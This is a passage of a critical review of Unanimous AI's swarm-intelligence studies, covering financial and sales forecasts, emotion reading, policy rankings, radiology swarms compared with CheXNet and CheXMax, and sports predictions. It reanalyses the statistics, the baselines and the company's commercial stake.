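Fixed answers may be the biggest difference. Most of the successes involved numerical estimates, which people can move slightly towards the group's, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to questions whose answers are separate categories. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2022) studied yes-or-no questions in *The Crowd Classification Problem* and found that exchanging opinions tends to enlarge the existing majority, whether it is right or wrong. Groups that started wrong became more wrong while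 appearing more certain. Voting could become less accurate even when the group's average numerical estimate had improved.

A swarm that estimates a percentage or picks from a scale is therefore closer to the successful experiments than one that picks the winner of a match. When a question has separate answers, the evidence suggests that a swarm will usually help if most members already lean towards the right one, but a simple vote would also be right in that case. To do better than the vote, the swarm needs well-informed members in the minority to pull harder or hold out longer than the rest. Becker's data suggest that they do this to some extent when the answer is a number, but a minority that can't explain its reasons can persuade others only by the strength of its pull.

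Groups that start with a strong shared bias remain a problem for every method that relies on social feedback alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews an experiment in which social influence made people more accurate and less polarised despite their political biases. It also cites later work showing that the outcome depends on how strong the bias is, and that small groups are more likely than large ones to find the truth.

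## The developer's comparisons of swarms with surveys of the same people

From 2017 to 2021, Unanimous AI and several academic partners published studies in which people answered questions alone and then again as a graphical swarm. These studies provide the most direct evidence on whether a swarm does better than an average or a vote of its members.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test changes one thing, whether people can react to each other while they answer, and keeps everything else the same. It needs:

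- **The same people and the same information.** A well-informed swarm can beat a badly informed survey for reasons that have nothing to do with swarming.
- **A random order.** People who always swarm second have already thought about the question once. Reversing the order for half of them would not help, because people who have just swarmed know the group's answer. It would be better for everyone to answer alone first and then, on a randomly chosen half of the questions, to reconsider alone instead of swarming.
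- **Equal time** for each method.
- **A strong baseline.** This means the mean or median for numbers and a well-designed vote for choices, not the typical member's score.
- **Many independent questions.** Four questions about the same week's market prices may be worth little more than one.
- **Analysis by question or session.** A swarm of 30 people gives one answer to each question, so it provides one result per question, not 30.
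- **Researchers without a commercial stake** in the outcome.

In every study below, people answered alone before they answered as a swarm. Nobody in the studies of traders, sweaters, facial emotions or policy priorities answered alone a second time for comparison.

### Financial traders

The company's best-known figure from this research, a 36% gain in accuracy among financial traders, comes from *Human Swarming Amplifies Accuracy and ROI when Forecasting Financial Markets* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2019). Every Tuesday for 19 weeks, between 7 and 36 self-described active traders forecast whether the S&P 500, gold, gold-mining shares and crude oil would be higher or lower by Friday. They filled in a survey and then answered as a swarm. Individuals were right 56.6% of the time, the most popular survey answer 66.2% and the swarm 77.0%.

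The 36% is the swarm's relative gain over the average individual, from 56.6% correct to 77.0%. That is a gain of 20.4 percentage points, of which the vote achieved 9.6 without any swarming. The swarm beat the vote by 10.8 points, a relative gain of 16%. The swarm and vote percentages fit 57 and 49 correct forecasts out of 74 (19 weeks of four forecasts should make 76, so two may have dropped out). The swarm therefore probably got eight more forecasts right than the vote.

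Schumann and colleagues report that this advantage is significant (p = 0.022). But gold and gold-mining shares usually move together, so a group that is right about one will often be right about the other, and the researchers report no analysis that treats each week as one unit. When they analysed the four markets separately, the swarm was significantly better than the vote only on the S&P 500.

The vote may also have been a weaker baseline than necessary. The traders chose among four answers: up or down, by a little or by a lot. If seven of 20 traders said "up a little", five said "up a lot" and eight said "down a little", the most popular answer would be "down a little", although 12 traders expected a rise. If the researchers counted votes this way, some of the vote's errors came from the counting. They describe the baseline only as the most popular prediction, which could mean the most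 popular of the four answers or the more popular direction.

They also simulated investing $1,000 based on each method's forecasts. The swarm's forecasts returned 13.3%, the vote's 8.9%, and holding the four assets 2.0%. The return for individuals is 0.7% in the abstract and 3.6% in the body of the paper. The difference between the swarm and the vote was not significant (p = 0.077), yet the researchers conclude that the swarm's return was "significantly higher".

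Later accounts have mixed up the figures. In his 2025 chapter, Rosenberg attributes the 36% to a 2017 study with Oxford University. But *Artificial Swarm Intelligence amplifies accuracy when predicting financial markets* (Rosenberg, Pescetelli and Willcox, 2017) reported 14 weeks of forecasts and a rise in accuracy from 61% to 77%, a gain of 26%. The 36% comes from the 2019 paper, whose only author from outside the company, Niccolò Pescetelli, listed his affiliation as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A company web page, *Swarm AI Increases Accuracy of Financial Forecasts by as Much as 43%*, describes 16 weeks and a partnership with Oxford. It gives 43% as the gain over individuals on crude oil alone, whereas the 2019 paper reports a 43% gain on the S&P 500.

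All three accounts cover the same four markets and report 77% accuracy for the swarm, so they are probably successive reports on one growing set of forecasts, not three separate confirmations. If so, individuals must have been right only about 44% of the time in the five weeks added after the first paper. The reported gain would then have grown from 26% to 36% because individuals became less accurate while the swarm's accuracy stayed the same.

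A follow-up, *Forecasting of Volatile Assets using Artificial Swarm Intelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2021), had co-authors at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon and covered cryptocurrencies and "meme stocks", shares that become popular on social media. Magoulas (2023) reports in a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *The wisdom of the crowd versus the power of the swarm*, that a virtual portfolio based on the swarm's picks gained about 2.3% a week over nine weeks, compared with 1.6% for the most popular survey picks. A vote is the right comparison, but nine weeks is too short to separate skill from luck when prices tend to rise and fall together.

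### Eight sweaters

In *Sales Forecasting, Polls vs Swarms*, Willcox, Rosenberg and Schumann, all of Unanimous AI, asked 13 young women interested in fashion to predict how eight new sweaters would sell over the 2018 holiday season. Each woman first ranked the sweaters in a survey, and the researchers ordered the sweaters by mean rank. Then, as a swarm, the women rated each sweater for trendiness and breadth of appeal, and eliminated sweaters one at a time until they had a full ranking.

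| Sweater | Rank in swarm | Rank in survey | Share of actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 23.4% |
| B | 3 | 7 | 21.7% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 16.8% |
| D | 5 | 2 | 15.4% |
| E | 6 | 8 | 12.0% |
| F | 4 | 5 | 8.4% |
| G | 8 | 4 | 1.2% |
| H | 7 | 6 | 1.1% |

The swarm's ranking was closer to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.29 for the survey. The swarm's top four sweaters sold 23.7% more units than the survey's top four (p = 0.0497), although both methods chose the same sweater as the likely best seller.

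The p-value reflects how much the survey result might vary with a different mix of similar women, but not how much the swarm's result might vary. To calculate it, Willcox and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from the 13 survey responses and counted how often the resulting ranking did as well as the swarm's. They had only one swarm and treated its ranking as fixed. A second swarm of 13 women might have put sweater B seventh, as the survey did.

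Before ranking the sweaters, the swarm also considered how trendy each one was and how many people it would appeal to. The survey could have asked about these too, since both are relevant to predicting sales, but it didn't. The study therefore can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of better questions, even though it rightly compares the swarm with an average of the same people's answers. With one group and eight products, it is best read as a promising pilot. Willcox and colleagues recommend using more products and more people.

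### Reading emotions from eyes

The largest of these studies, *Enhancing Group Social Perceptiveness through a Swarm-based Decision-Making Platform* by Askay, Metcalf and colleagues, tested 302 students at California Polytechnic State University. They belonged to 61 teams of three to six who were already working together on course projects. The study used Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a standard test in which people look at a photograph of a pair of eyes and choose which of four words describes the person's emotion. Students first took the test alone online. One to three weeks later, each team took it again as a swarm, with up to 60 seconds per question. To discourage conformity, the researchers hid the other members' magnets, so students saw only the puck.

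Individuals got 31.5% of the 35 usable questions wrong, and the swarms got 15.3% wrong. The more important comparison is with the most popular answer in each team, which was wrong 25.9% of the time, but the researchers counted every tie as an error. Small teams often tie, because four people can easily split two against two, and 12% of the votes were tied. The swarms failed to agree on only 0.6% of questions.

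The researchers then scored the ties more fairly. If the right answer was one of two that tied, the team received half a point, the average result of tossing a coin. The vote's error rate fell to 19.3%, and the swarm's advantage shrank from 10.7 percentage points to 4.0. That is about 1.4 questions out of 35, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 2.5 questions. Well over half of the original advantage came from how the researchers had scored ties. The remaining advantage is statistically significant (p < 0.002).

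This is the company's best evidence that graphical swarms can beat a vote of their own members, because it comes from 61 swarms instead of one or two. But the result has two other possible explanations. Askay and colleagues acknowledge that students may have remembered the photographs, although nobody had told them the right answers. Also, only 266 of the 302 students completed the test alone, so if the other 36 joined their teams' swarms, some swarms had more members than the votes they were compared with.

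The same data seem to have supported several publications. *Amplifying the Social Intelligence of Teams Through Human Swarming* reports the same results for the same 61 teams, and *Amplifying the Collective Intelligence of Teams with Swarm AI* describes 60 teams of the same size. In March 2019, Unanimous AI's *Swarm Platform Amplifies the Intelligence of Networked Business Teams* announced what it called a new Cal Poly study, with a 41% reduction in errors on "subjective judgement tasks". The study's paper was *Artificial Swarming Shown to Amplify Accuracy of Group Decisions* (Willcox, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020). A fall from 25.9% to 15.3% is a 41% reduction, and these teams also had three to six members, so this is probably the eye test again, with ties counted as errors. With ties scored fairly, the reduction would be 21%.

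Earlier research had found that teams whose members score well on the eye test tend to do well on many other tasks, so Askay and colleagues suggest that swarms will too. This doesn't follow, because the earlier scores measured the members' own skill at reading people, which presumably helped them work together. Combining a team's answers more effectively raises its score without making any member better at reading faces. Giving groups an IQ test would test the claim more directly, and the company has done this with conversational swarms.

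### Policy priorities and shared payoffs

For questions with no correct answer, the company has asked whether people like the swarm's result. In an early test with 43 people, 74% thought that the swarm's list of political priorities represented the group better than a majority vote did. A larger experiment with a stronger baseline was less favourable to the swarm.

For *Prioritizing Policy Objectives in Polarized Groups using Artificial Swarm Intelligence* (2021), Willcox and Rosenberg worked with Mark Burgman of Imperial College London and Alexandru Marcoci of the University of North Carolina. They recruited 237 British voters, roughly balanced between Labour and the Conservatives. Sixty-seven of them, in groups of 8 to 20, ranked six policy objectives on each of three questions. The researchers chose the questions on which Labour and Conservative voters had disagreed most in a pilot study.

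The voters first ranked the objectives alone, and the researchers combined their rankings in two ways. The majority method ordered the objectives by how many people had put each one first. The Borda count uses each person's full ranking. An objective gets one point for a first place, two for a second and so on, and the lowest total wins. Each group then swarmed repeatedly, eliminating the least important objective each time. Finally, the members ranked the three lists by how satisfied they were with each, without knowing which method had produced which. The other 170 voters, who had not helped to make any of the lists, did the same.

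Members preferred the swarm's list to the majority list on all three questions, but the preference was significant on only one. They showed no significant preference between the swarm and the Borda count on any question. Among the 170 outsiders, both methods did significantly better than the majority method, and the Borda count did slightly but not significantly better than the swarm (p = 0.233). Outsiders significantly preferred the Borda list from two of the four groups and the swarm's list from one.

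The majority method was easy to beat because it counted only first choices and the researchers broke ties at random. If three of the six objectives got no first-choice votes from a group of eight, those three would end up in random order at the bottom of the list. Unsurprisingly, people preferred a list that took account of their other choices.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, fairly summarised the experiment as finding that swarming was more satisfying than majority voting and about as satisfying as the Borda count. This is close to a null result for the technology, because a Borda count needs no special software and people don't have to be online at the same time. The experiment doesn't show that the two methods are equally good in general, because it had only four swarms, however many people judged their lists, and it measured satisfaction rather than accuracy. Still, it had the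 best baseline of any experiment in this group, and the blind judging by outsiders removed the risk that people would favour a list because they had worked on it.

The company had reported a better result in *Artificial Swarms find Social Optima* (Rosenberg and Willcox, 2018). Members chose among three options that paid each of them different amounts of money, without knowing what the others would receive. According to Magoulas, swarms picked the option with the highest total payoff 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a plurality vote of the same people and 58% for the Borda count.

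It makes sense that a swarm would do well here, because votes and rankings leave out how much people care. Suppose two people would each earn $6 from option A and $5 from option B, and a third would earn $1 from A and $9 from B. A wins the vote by two to one, but B pays the group $19 in total and A only $13. In a swarm, the third person can pull harder. But a survey could ask people how much each option is worth to them and add up the answers. If they answered honestly, it would find the option with the highest total value every time. People might exaggerate their answers, but they could also do that in a swarm, by pulling at full strength for a small gain.

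### The company's stake in the results

The company that sells the software employed authors on all of these papers, and its staff helped run some of the research. According to the acknowledgements in the paper on traders, David Baltaxe, the company's president, was one of two people who coordinated the weekly sessions. A grant from the US National Science Foundation paid for part of that work.

The company has also used the results to sell its products. Its page on the traders ends by offering the platform to businesses. The company announced the 41% reduction in errors a week after unveiling Swarm at a technology festival. A January 2019 release, *Swarm AI Improves Decision Making of Business Teams*, uses the term "business teams" for participants whom the paper calls college students.

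None of this suggests that anyone invented data, and the company itself published the unfavourable comparison with the Borda count and the fairer scoring of ties. A commercial stake is more likely to affect researchers' choices, such as which baseline to put in the headline. The traders' gain is 36% against individuals and 16% against a vote. The students' errors fell by 41% or by 21%, depending on how one scores ties. In both cases the company publicised the larger number. It could also have left unsuccessful sessions unpublished. Researchers could remove this doubt by publishing their plan for each study, including the baseline, before the first session.

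The academic co-authors brought resources that the company would have found hard to supply, with Cal Poly providing dozens of established teams and political science experts helping to write the policy questions. University partners also make it more likely that somebody will object to a weak comparison, and the studies with them tend to have more groups or better baselines than the sweater study. But the academic co-authors used the company's platform and published with its staff, so these studies are not independent replications. The co-authors also could not have removed the problem of the proprietary weighting unless the company let them switch it off.

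### A test by someone outside the company

Magoulas ran the closest thing to an outside test. Unanimous AI gave him access to its platform and trained him to use it, but he designed the experiment and analysed the results himself. He used Slider Swarm, a newer version of the software in which each member moves a marker along a scale instead of pulling a puck. Forty-eight friends, relatives and acquaintances answered ten general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's population is left-handed. They had 25 seconds to answer alone, then another 25 to adjust their answers while watching everyone else's.

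The time limits were equal, and the baseline was the mean of the same people's first answers, so this study avoids two of the usual problems. The swarm's mean was closer to the truth than the baseline on five questions, further away on four and no different on one. Three of the differences were statistically significant, and all three were improvements. Magoulas concludes that swarming improved the group's accuracy.

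His figures support a more cautious conclusion. Across the ten questions, the average error of the group's mean fell from about 9.9 percentage points to 9.0. Nearly 80% of that gain came from one question, about the share of the world's population once under British rule, on which the error fell from 16.8 points to 9.3. On the other nine questions, the average error barely changed, from 9.2 to 9.0. His significance tests resampled people within each question, so they can't show whether swarming would help on new questions.

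The software may have caused one of the losses. To keep members from sitting idle, it prompted them to move their markers by at least two percentage points. When Magoulas asked how much of the planet is covered by water, the group's mean in the first round was 71%, which was almost exactly right. In the second round, 18 of the 48 members moved by exactly two points, and the mean rose to 73%.

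## Studies of doctors reading medical images as a swarm

Radiologists often disagree about what an image shows, and a wrong reading can harm a patient. Medical images are a useful test for swarms because the participants are experts and later treatment often reveals who was right. Researchers have tried graphical swarms on chest X-rays at Stanford and Duke universities, and on knee scans at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

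Rosenberg presented this work as part of his safety argument. He told Diagnostics World (2018) that most AI research mistakenly aims to take people out of the loop, and that connecting groups of people is "a safer approach for AI systems". According to Radiology Today, he approached Stanford's radiology department about testing a swarm against CheXNet, Stanford's software for detecting pneumonia.

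### Where the 33% figure comes from

The company's best-known medical claim is that swarming reduces diagnostic errors by 33%. It comes from *Artificial Swarm Intelligence employed to Amplify Diagnostic Accuracy in Radiology*, a pilot study by Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2018). Eight radiologists judged how likely it was that each of 50 chest X-rays showed pneumonia. They looked at each X-ray for a few seconds, and the researchers recorded each person's first input as an individual diagnosis. The group then moved the puck to one of five probability ranges, and then to a value within that range. Individuals were right 73% of the time and the swarm 82%, so the error rate fell from 27% to 18%.

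The Stanford Daily's *Artificial swarm intelligence diagnoses pneumonia better than individual computer or doctor* (2018) reported the figure that September. But the pilot compared individual diagnoses made after a few seconds with a swarm diagnosis that could take up to 90 seconds more. It also did not include an average or vote of the eight individual answers. Individuals could choose only a range, so a radiologist who chose 40–60% had not indicated whether pneumonia was more likely than not, whereas the swarm went on to pick a value. The researchers acknowledge that future studies should let individuals answer more precisely.

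The pilot's abstract also describes the swarm as 22% more accurate than CheXNet, which was right on 60% of the X-rays. The 22% is a difference in percentage points, while the 33% is a relative reduction in errors. By the relative measure, the swarm made 55% fewer errors than CheXNet.

### The Stanford and Duke study

The full study, by Patel and colleagues, improved on the pilot. Thirteen radiologists, with an average of 7.8 years of experience, worked in two groups of seven and six. For each of 50 chest X-rays, they answered a questionnaire alone, with no time limit, and then immediately answered again as a swarm. This time the researchers also calculated the average of the individual probabilities and a majority vote.

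The researchers had a good way of deciding which diagnoses were right. A case counted as pneumonia only if a radiologist's first reading was positive, the patient was treated with antibiotics, and both the patient and a follow-up scan then showed improvement. A case counted as healthy only if the first reading was negative, the patient received no antibiotics, and a CT scan within a day showed no pneumonia. Twenty patients had pneumonia and 30 did not. These rules excluded every X-ray that the original radiologist had misread, so the test can't show whether swarms help with the images that doctors misread in practice.

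The table combines the results of both groups and includes two AI models, CheXNet and its successor CheXMax.

| Method | Correct | AUC | Brier score | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual radiologists | 76% | 0.785 | 0.179 | 0.266 |
| Average of their probabilities | 80% | 0.853 | 0.140 | 0.264 |
| Swarm | 84% | 0.868 | 0.134 | 0.233 |
| CheXNet | 70% | 0.685 | 0.210 | 0.397 |
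| CheXMax | 82% | 0.938 | 0.287 | 0.357 |

The swarm had an error rate of 16%, compared with 24% for individuals, which is again a reduction of one third. Averaging the same people's answers gave an error rate of 20%, so the swarm's was one fifth lower. The majority vote also had an error rate of 20%.

In each group, the average was right on 40 of the 50 X-rays and the swarm on 42. In the group of seven, the swarm detected one more case of pneumonia than the average did and raised one fewer false alarm. In the group of six, the swarm detected two more cases.

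Patel and colleagues report that, in the combined results, the swarm did significantly better than individuals on every measure. It did significantly better than the average on percentage correct (p < 0.05) and mean absolute error (p < 0.01), but not on AUC or the Brier score. Within each group, the difference between 42 and 40 was not significant.

The difference in percentage correct is significant only when the researchers pool the two groups and count 100 cases. Both groups read the same 50 X-rays, so an image that misled one group probably often misled the other. Even if the 100 cases were independent, four extra correct answers would be weak evidence. At best, the swarms corrected four of the average's mistakes and made no new ones. If each method were equally likely to be the right one in each of those four cases, the same method would be right in all four one time in eight, a p-value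 of 0.125.

Mean absolute error is also an unfair way to compare a swarm with an average on questions like these. If a patient has pneumonia, the right answer is 100%, so every doctor who misses guesses too low. Averaging can't reduce errors that all go in the same direction, and in both groups the average scored exactly the same as the individuals (0.269 and 0.260). A swarm can reduce the error just by giving answers closer to 0% or 100%, which the squaring in the interpolation formula encourages. The Brier score penalises confident wrong answers more heavily, and the swarm was barely ahead on that measure.

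The small gain also took a lot of the radiologists' time. Each session lasted two hours, so the group of seven spent a combined 14 hours on 50 X-rays, or nearly 17 minutes per X-ray. Seven separate answers, at a minute or less each, would have taken at most seven minutes per X-ray. The researchers concede that a swarm may be unnecessary for such a simple task.

### CheXNet, CheXMax and the combined system

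CheXNet was trained on a large public collection of X-rays that software had labelled by scanning doctors' written reports, a method that produces many wrong labels. For CheXMax, the researchers retrained the same network on a newer collection whose labels allowed for uncertainty. CheXNet did worse than the average radiologist in this study, so beating it was not much of an achievement. CheXMax read 41 X-rays correctly, one fewer than each swarm, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.423).

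CheXMax was significantly better than the swarm at ranking patients from least to most likely to have pneumonia, which is what AUC measures. The swarm had the better Brier score, but mainly because CheXMax's probabilities were on an odd scale, where the researchers counted anything above about 4% as a diagnosis of pneumonia. Taken literally, these probabilities had a Brier score of 0.287, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Rescaling them using other patients' results could have removed much of this disadvantage without changing the ranking.

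The model and the swarms made different mistakes. CheXMax detected 18 of the 20 cases of pneumonia, while each swarm detected 14. But CheXMax raised seven false alarms among the 30 patients without pneumonia, and each swarm raised two.

Patel and colleagues combined these strengths by letting CheXMax read all 50 X-rays and having the swarms decide the 20 it was least certain about. This raised accuracy to 91%. CheXMax had diagnosed pneumonia in seven of the 20, and each of the two swarms reread all seven. They overruled the model in 11 of those 14 readings, 10 times correctly. The swarms agreed with all of its negative diagnoses, so the entire improvement came from at most seven X-rays.

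The researchers didn't test the same system with the average of the radiologists' separate answers in place of the swarm. The average was almost as good as the swarm at recognising patients without pneumonia, so it might have corrected most of the same false alarms.

This result doesn't fit well with Rosenberg's argument for keeping people in the loop, because the most accurate system in the study left 30 of the 50 X-rays to software alone. The doctors were still valuable for checking the doubtful cases.

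### Pairing doctors with AI in 2025 and 2026

CheXNet and CheXMax date from 2019 or earlier, so these comparisons can't show whether a swarm would beat a current model.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI model. The model dates from 2019 and learned from the same kind of data as CheXMax. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both came from the same X-ray. The predictions helped when the model was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. (Accuracy here means agreement with the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.)

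Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to leave a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. This supports the way Patel and colleagues divided the X-rays between CheXMax and the swarms. It also suggests caution about showing the software's results to members during a swarm, which Patel and colleagues didn't test.

Radiologists in the 2026 experiment improved when they could see the patient's history. The X-ray swarms had only the image, so they may have lacked the kind of information that gives human doctors an advantage over the software.

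In a June 2025 study summarised in UCSF CoDEx's *Editor's Pick*, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues pooled separate diagnoses from doctors and language models, so the doctors didn't need to interact with anyone. The study covered more than 2,100 written cases and over 40,000 diagnoses. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups did better than doctors or AI alone, because people and machines made different mistakes, which cancelled out.

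Curtis Langlotz, one of the radiologists in the Stanford study, gave Knowable Magazine a similar reason for keeping both. He argues that if software detects 95% of the nodules on lung scans and radiologists detect 90%, the radiologists will still catch some that the software missed. His numbers are hypothetical, but CheXMax and the swarms showed the same pattern with false alarms.

### Knee scans at UCSF

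The UCSF study, which Shah and colleagues released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022, used a harder task. Three specialists and five trainees looked for damage to the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee, on 36 MRI scans. Every patient later had keyhole surgery, so the researchers could check the readings against what the surgeon found. The doctors first read the scans alone and rated their confidence. Fifteen days later they read them again in two swarms, one of specialists and one of trainees, with a minute to look at each scan and another minute to agree. After a further 15 days, three of the trainees formed a second trainee swarm.

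The table shows how well each method agreed with the surgeons, measured by Cohen's kappa, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group | Majority vote | Most confident member | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.24) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.35) | 0.34 (0.16 to 0.53) |
| Five trainees | 0.07 (−0.04 to 0.19) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.26) | 0.37 (0.16 to 0.61) |
| Three trainees | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.09) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.17) | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.47) |

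The swarm did best in all three rows, and its gains over the vote are much larger than in the X-ray study. But the intervals are wide, and those for the swarm and the vote overlap in every row. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, especially when both methods used the same scans. Still, Shah and colleagues state that they had too little data to show a statistically significant advantage over individuals or a majority vote. Individual specialists' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, so the best did almost as well as the swarm.

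Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. According to the surgeons, 15 of the knees had no damage. The specialists' majority vote was right about only two of these, and their swarm was right about eight. However, the vote detected all 21 damaged knees, while the swarm missed two. Overall, the vote was right about whether a knee was damaged on 23 scans and the swarm on 27. Whether the swarm's result is preferable depends on how harmful an unnecessary operation is compared with a missed injury.

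All the kappas are low, partly because the doctors saw only one type of image from each scan and had no clinical notes. The surgeons' findings are also an imperfect standard, since a knee can heal or get worse between the scan and the operation. When the researchers used the most senior specialist's readings as the standard, the trainees' swarms still did better than their votes, but by a smaller margin. The kappas were 0.36 for the swarm and 0.27 for the vote with three trainees, and 0.39 and 0.32 with five.

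The way the researchers counted the answers may also have affected the comparison. The doctors had six options: no damage, damage in one of four regions, or damage in more than one region. Shah and colleagues grouped these into three classes: none, one region and more than one. Suppose one specialist sees no damage and the other two see damage in different regions. If the researchers grouped the answers before counting votes, as they seem to have done, "one region" wins by two to one. In the swarm, those two specialists would pull towards different answers, which would give "none" a better chance. The swarm could therefore raise fewer false alarms even if the doctors learned nothing from it.

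Three doctors can also each choose a different one of the three classes, and the researchers don't explain how they settled such ties. In the study of students reading emotions from eyes, the scoring of ties accounted for more than half of the swarm's apparent advantage over a vote.

Leaving out the one scan on which the five trainees could not agree treats the methods equally, but the trainees' score then covers only the scans on which they reached an answer. A hospital would still need a diagnosis for that patient. Groups could fail to agree more often with more doctors or more difficult scans.

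An AI model trained on knee scans labelled by UCSF radiologists had a kappa of 0.10, about the same as the specialists' vote. It recognised only two of the 15 healthy knees, perhaps because it had learned the radiologists' tendency to overdiagnose damage. Both research teams suggest using swarms to label images for training future models. Swarms may be better suited to this than to daily diagnosis, because labelling is less urgent and each careful label can be used many times.

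### Why a second reading can't isolate feedback

As in the comparisons with surveys, nobody in either study answered alone a second time, so we can't tell what the doctors would have answered if they had simply looked again. The 15-day gap at UCSF doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose a specialist finds damage in almost every knee, then suspects she was too quick to do so. Two weeks later she demands clearer evidence. If her colleagues do the same, the group will raise fewer false alarms and miss a few more injuries, as the swarm did, even if none of them reacts to the others.

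There is some evidence that practice alone does not explain the gains. The three trainees in the second swarm were reading the scans for the third time, yet they did worse than the five had done on their second reading. Shah and colleagues take the difference as a sign that larger swarms do better. But the two confidence intervals overlap widely, and the three who returned may not have been typical of the five.

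Agarwal and colleagues also found no evidence that the order in which radiologists saw different kinds of information affected the quality of their diagnoses. They randomized the order and usually left at least two weeks between readings of the same patient's case. A study of swarms could use the same gap and randomly choose which scans the doctors reread alone.

### Funding, interests and later work

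Four of the X-ray study's authors worked for Unanimous AI. Patel and colleagues state that the other authors controlled the methods and analysis, and that no company paid for the study specifically. Part of the funding came from a US National Science Foundation award. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes the award as a small-business grant for "MedSwarm", a planned radiology product that uses artificial swarm intelligence. The grant was meant to show that a commercial product was feasible.

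The UCSF study was more independent. None of its authors listed an affiliation with Unanimous AI, and a grant from the US National Institutes of Health paid for it. But the company provided the software for free, and the UCSF Center for Intelligent Imaging calls the work a research collaboration with the company. Unanimous AI's *Radiology Case Study Swarm AI* (2021) lists the university as a "customer". In its account of the paper, the company wrote that the researchers had "reported significant improvements in diagnostic accuracy". That is defensible in everyday language, but readers of medical research will take "significant" to mean statistically significant, which the improvements were not.

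Nobody appears to have published a later clinical study that repeats either experiment. Shah and colleagues suggested breast cancer screening in Europe as a first application, because two doctors already read each mammogram there.

The most similar recent work uses slower feedback. CHIBE, a health research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Damon Centola's group has reduced diagnostic errors by using decentralised networks like those in the experiment by Becker and colleagues. Such a network could be the comparison group that both swarm studies lack.

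## Forecasting records against experts, bookmakers and markets

Unanimous AI has been predicting sports results since 2015, and its claims that small groups of fans can beat experts, bookmakers and prediction markets come largely from this work. A group's judgement is easier to test in sport than in a hospital because the results are undisputed, a season has hundreds of games, and bookmakers publish odds on each one.

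### One race at 540 to 1

In May 2016, TechRepublic reporter Hope Reese challenged Unanimous AI to predict the Kentucky Derby. According to Digital Trends, 20 knowledgeable racing fans used UNU to name the first four finishers in order, a bet called a superfecta. The company's *Swarm A.I. Correctly Predicts the Kentucky Derby* (2016) reports that their picks appeared a day before the race. All four were right, and the bet paid 540 to 1.

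The prediction was published before the race, but it was much likelier to succeed than a random pick because the fans had chosen horses that many other people also liked. Twenty horses can fill the first four places in 116,280 ways. The payout depends on how many people backed each order, so odds of 540 to 1 mean that bettors as a whole gave this one a chance of roughly 1 in 540, or somewhat less after allowing for the track's cut.

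Suppose a skilled swarm would name the right four once in 100 races and an ordinary bettor once in 540. A hit is then about five times as likely from the skilled swarm, so it is weak evidence of skill. A miss would be almost no evidence against skill, because even the skilled swarm misses 99 times in 100. Selection is a bigger problem. The same release claims that UNU had already beaten the experts on the Oscars, college football and ice hockey's Stanley Cup, so the Derby was one of several public attempts, and it became famous because it succeeded. The company later wrote that "no one – not even UNU" could reliably beat odds of 500 to 1.

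Morris (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Fails on Kentucky Derby Predictions*, reported that the company's second attempt, in 2017 with a swarm of racing experts, fell short. According to the company's own account, *Swarming the Kentucky Derby*, the swarm named two of the first four horses, while its members had averaged 1.6 on their own. None of them had picked Lookin at Lee, a 32-to-1 outsider that finished in the first four, and the superfecta paid 76,000 to 1. The company concluded that some outcomes are not predictable. That is fair, but luck must then also have contributed to its success in 2016.

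Other publicised forecasts are harder to score. Two weeks after the 2016 Derby, Reese gathered friends and colleagues to predict the Preakness Stakes. The group found the race too uncertain to name the first four and gave the horse Exaggerator a 32% chance of an upset. Exaggerator won, and the company reported the result under the heading *UNU wins again…*, although the group had thought he would probably lose.

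Unanimous AI (2026) published six forecasts for the 2026 Super Bowl by 40 fans on Thinkscape, including which team would win against the bookmakers' handicap and the number of sacks. Four were right. Guessing by coin toss would get at least four of six right 34% of the time, and the forecasts are not independent because they concern the same game.

The timing of a report can also make a forecast look better than it is. In VentureBeat's *I asked an AI swarm to fill out a March Madness bracket*, Rosenberg reported that 50 fans had predicted a whole college basketball tournament and stood in the top 1.4% of about 30 million entries, which means about 420,000 entries were doing at least as well. He wrote the article while the tournament was still going on and acknowledged that anything could happen.

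A complete list of Unanimous AI's advance predictions would show how typical its successes are, but none seems to be public. The company's *Publications* page lists papers, not predictions. Yet by early 2018 it was forming weekly swarms on five sports leagues and offering to email the picks to anyone who signed up. Someone tossing a coin to make ten even-odds picks a week in each of five leagues would get seven or more right in at least one league in about six weeks out of ten.

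### College bowl games

Most of the longer series use bets against the spread, a handicap that makes each side close to an even chance. If Tennessee is favoured by 2.5 points over Houston, a bet on Tennessee wins only if Tennessee wins by three or more. Someone guessing at random should be right half the time, but a bettor who must risk $110 to win $100 needs to be right 52.4% of the time to break even.

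Unanimous AI's *75 Fans crush ESPN's predictions by using Swarm A.I* describes the earliest and smallest series, in which the company recruited 75 fans on Reddit to predict nine college bowl games in the 2015 season. The swarm got six right against the spread, and the average fan got 4.64. The page lists five correct picks for experts at ESPN, the sports broadcaster, in one place and four in another, so the swarm beat them by one or two games.

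The company's later papers report the result as 70% of ten games. The swarm had forecast six of nine games correctly. The tenth forecast was a different kind of bet, made before the semi-finals, that Alabama would be national champion, and it was also correct.

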